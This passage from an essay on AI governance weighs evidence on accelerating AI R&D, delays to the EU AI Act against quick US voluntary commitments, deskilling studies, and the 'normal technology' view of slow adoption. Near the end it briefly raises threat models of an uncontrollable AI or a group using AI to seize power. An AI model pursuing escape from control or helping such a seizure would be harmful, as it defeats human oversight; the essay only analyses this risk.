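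Other evidence points to a smaller acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Earlier in the year, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

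A doubling is therefore a safer estimate than a sevenfold increase, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Governments that want to know how much time they have must take much on trust.

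### What institutions did in the meantime

The European Union's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

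The earlier of the new dates is sixteen months later than the original. If AI is improving at twice its former speed, it will advance as far in those sixteen months as it used to in 32. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would fall as far in that time as it previously did in nine and a half years.

American institutions have set much shorter deadlines. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

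| Step | Start | Due or completed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the first group of high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU amendment postponing those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Signing, September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Minimum standards for internal controls | Signing, September 2026 | January 2027 | 4 months |

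The American deadlines suggest that a government and rival companies can act within months when the steps are cheap and nobody has to stop building anything. In Carlsmith's terms, these steps mostly improve risk evaluation and do little for capability restraint, because an auditor who finds a serious danger may have no power to halt the work. A company can also meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor hasn't examined anything yet.

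The European delay is harder to judge. The technical standards that companies needed to comply with the law were late, so starting on time might have meant enforcing unclear rules. Postponing the duties may have been sensible. But the EU had years to prepare, and failing to get the standards ready shows a lack of the competence the law depends on.

AI companies are also discussing something closer to restraint. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. This could keep developers in the sweet spot longer by tying progress in capabilities to progress in safety.

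Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its curve. Such a quick exchange between rivals is encouraging, though publishing a curve doesn't commit anyone to stop. A company could also stay within a limit on pretraining loss while making its models much more capable through later training. Mowshowitz adds that the scores are hard to compare between companies because their models divide up text differently.

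### How reliance on AI could weaken people's influence

So far, competence has only had to grow quickly enough. But relying on AI could also reduce the competence a society already has. In the threshold model, that would make the loss, d, larger in every round.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence large institutions in two ways. One is explicit, as when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. The other is implicit: institutions depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and so have to keep them reasonably well off. The argument then has four steps:

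1. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever AI is better or cheaper.
2. Institutions come to depend less on people.
3. People's demands carry less weight, and the institutions gradually stop serving them.
4. Institutions that no longer serve people use their money and power to change other institutions too.

A government funded by income taxes needs its citizens to be educated and productive. If it is funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Rulers who know that human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd also have a reason to avoid provoking one. An AI security force might remove that reason.

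Some remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the state for their living, and it would no longer need them for revenue.

This argument is mainly about influence, but it also bears on competence. Leaders learn that a policy is failing from strikes, resignations and falling tax receipts, which also give them a reason to change it. If people lose those forms of pressure, a government could have less reason to follow advice even as the advice improves.

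Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence states that live largely on oil or similar income, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It was a well-established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it still is one. Good institutions may therefore survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, in which case societies that start out competent would again do best. But Norway still taxes and employs its people, so its case doesn't show what would happen if the state hardly needed them.

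Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect AI to replace it. Suppose it costs a grid operator 100 to train an engineer, who then brings in 20 a year, so the training pays for itself after five years. If the operator expects AI to take over the job in four, it will get back only 80 and won't train anyone. If the AI then arrives later than expected, the country will have neither the AI nor the engineer in the meantime.

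### Doctors and programmers who practise less

There is some direct evidence that professionals lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

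The researchers compared examinations that the doctors carried out *without* AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of about a fifth.

However, the study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients may therefore explain part of the drop.

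Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) avoid this problem in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by running a randomised experiment. They had 52 mostly junior software developers work on tasks with an unfamiliar programming library and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

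The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a developer needs to check an AI's work. But participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. They chose their own approach, so the more curious developers may simply have learned more. The experiment also measured learning over a single session, so it can't show whether experienced developers forget what they already know.

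Office workers may become less careful when they trust AI. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and those with more confidence in it reported doing less critical thinking. The survey relies on people's own accounts of how hard they think, so it is weaker evidence than the other two studies.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation gets them home. The loss matters when people have to take over from AI or judge whether it is right, as the energy minister's engineers would if the grid system failed in a cold snap. The operator could have them run the control room without AI for one day a month, much as pilots practise for emergencies in simulators. This takes foresight but no great wisdom. The main obstacle may be cost, since a competitor that skips the practice will look more efficient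 until something goes wrong.

### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have much longer to adapt than most of these worries imply. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform society over decades. Researchers may invent better methods very quickly, but companies then have to build useful products, people have to adopt them and organisations have to change how they work, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

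Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners saw little productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings, jobs and training to take advantage of electricity. Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

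Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

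They also count regulation among the speed limits, and name the EU AI Act as an example. The Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, which is a small setback for their argument because they expected the Act to help slow down risky uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since responded to faster AI progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan maintains that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

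In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of AI adoption. They also call for "dramatic institutional change" and are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study the bottlenecks. On their account, slow adoption gives institutions time to reform but does not itself bring about the reform.

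Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, also sees slow adoption, describing AI as still "a rounding error in everyday life" and saying the revolution could take a century. Lambert thinks society has more inertia now than it did in earlier periods of rapid change.

The evidence for slow adoption is good, but it is reassuring only about dangers that spread through ordinary use. If AI puts people out of work one industry at a time, governments can watch the first industries and prepare for the rest. They would get no such warning if a single company built an AI it couldn't control, or if a small group used one to seize power. The attack on HAWK needed one model and one researcher, and didn't depend on any industry adopting AI first.

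Slow adoption also delays the help AI can give. A ministry that takes twenty years to learn to use AI advisers will lack good ones for most of that time. AI companies are among the fastest to adopt their own products, and they use them to build the next generation. The companies that set the pace of AI development would therefore get most of the early benefit, while an energy ministry with strict security rules and slow procurement would be among the last to benefit.
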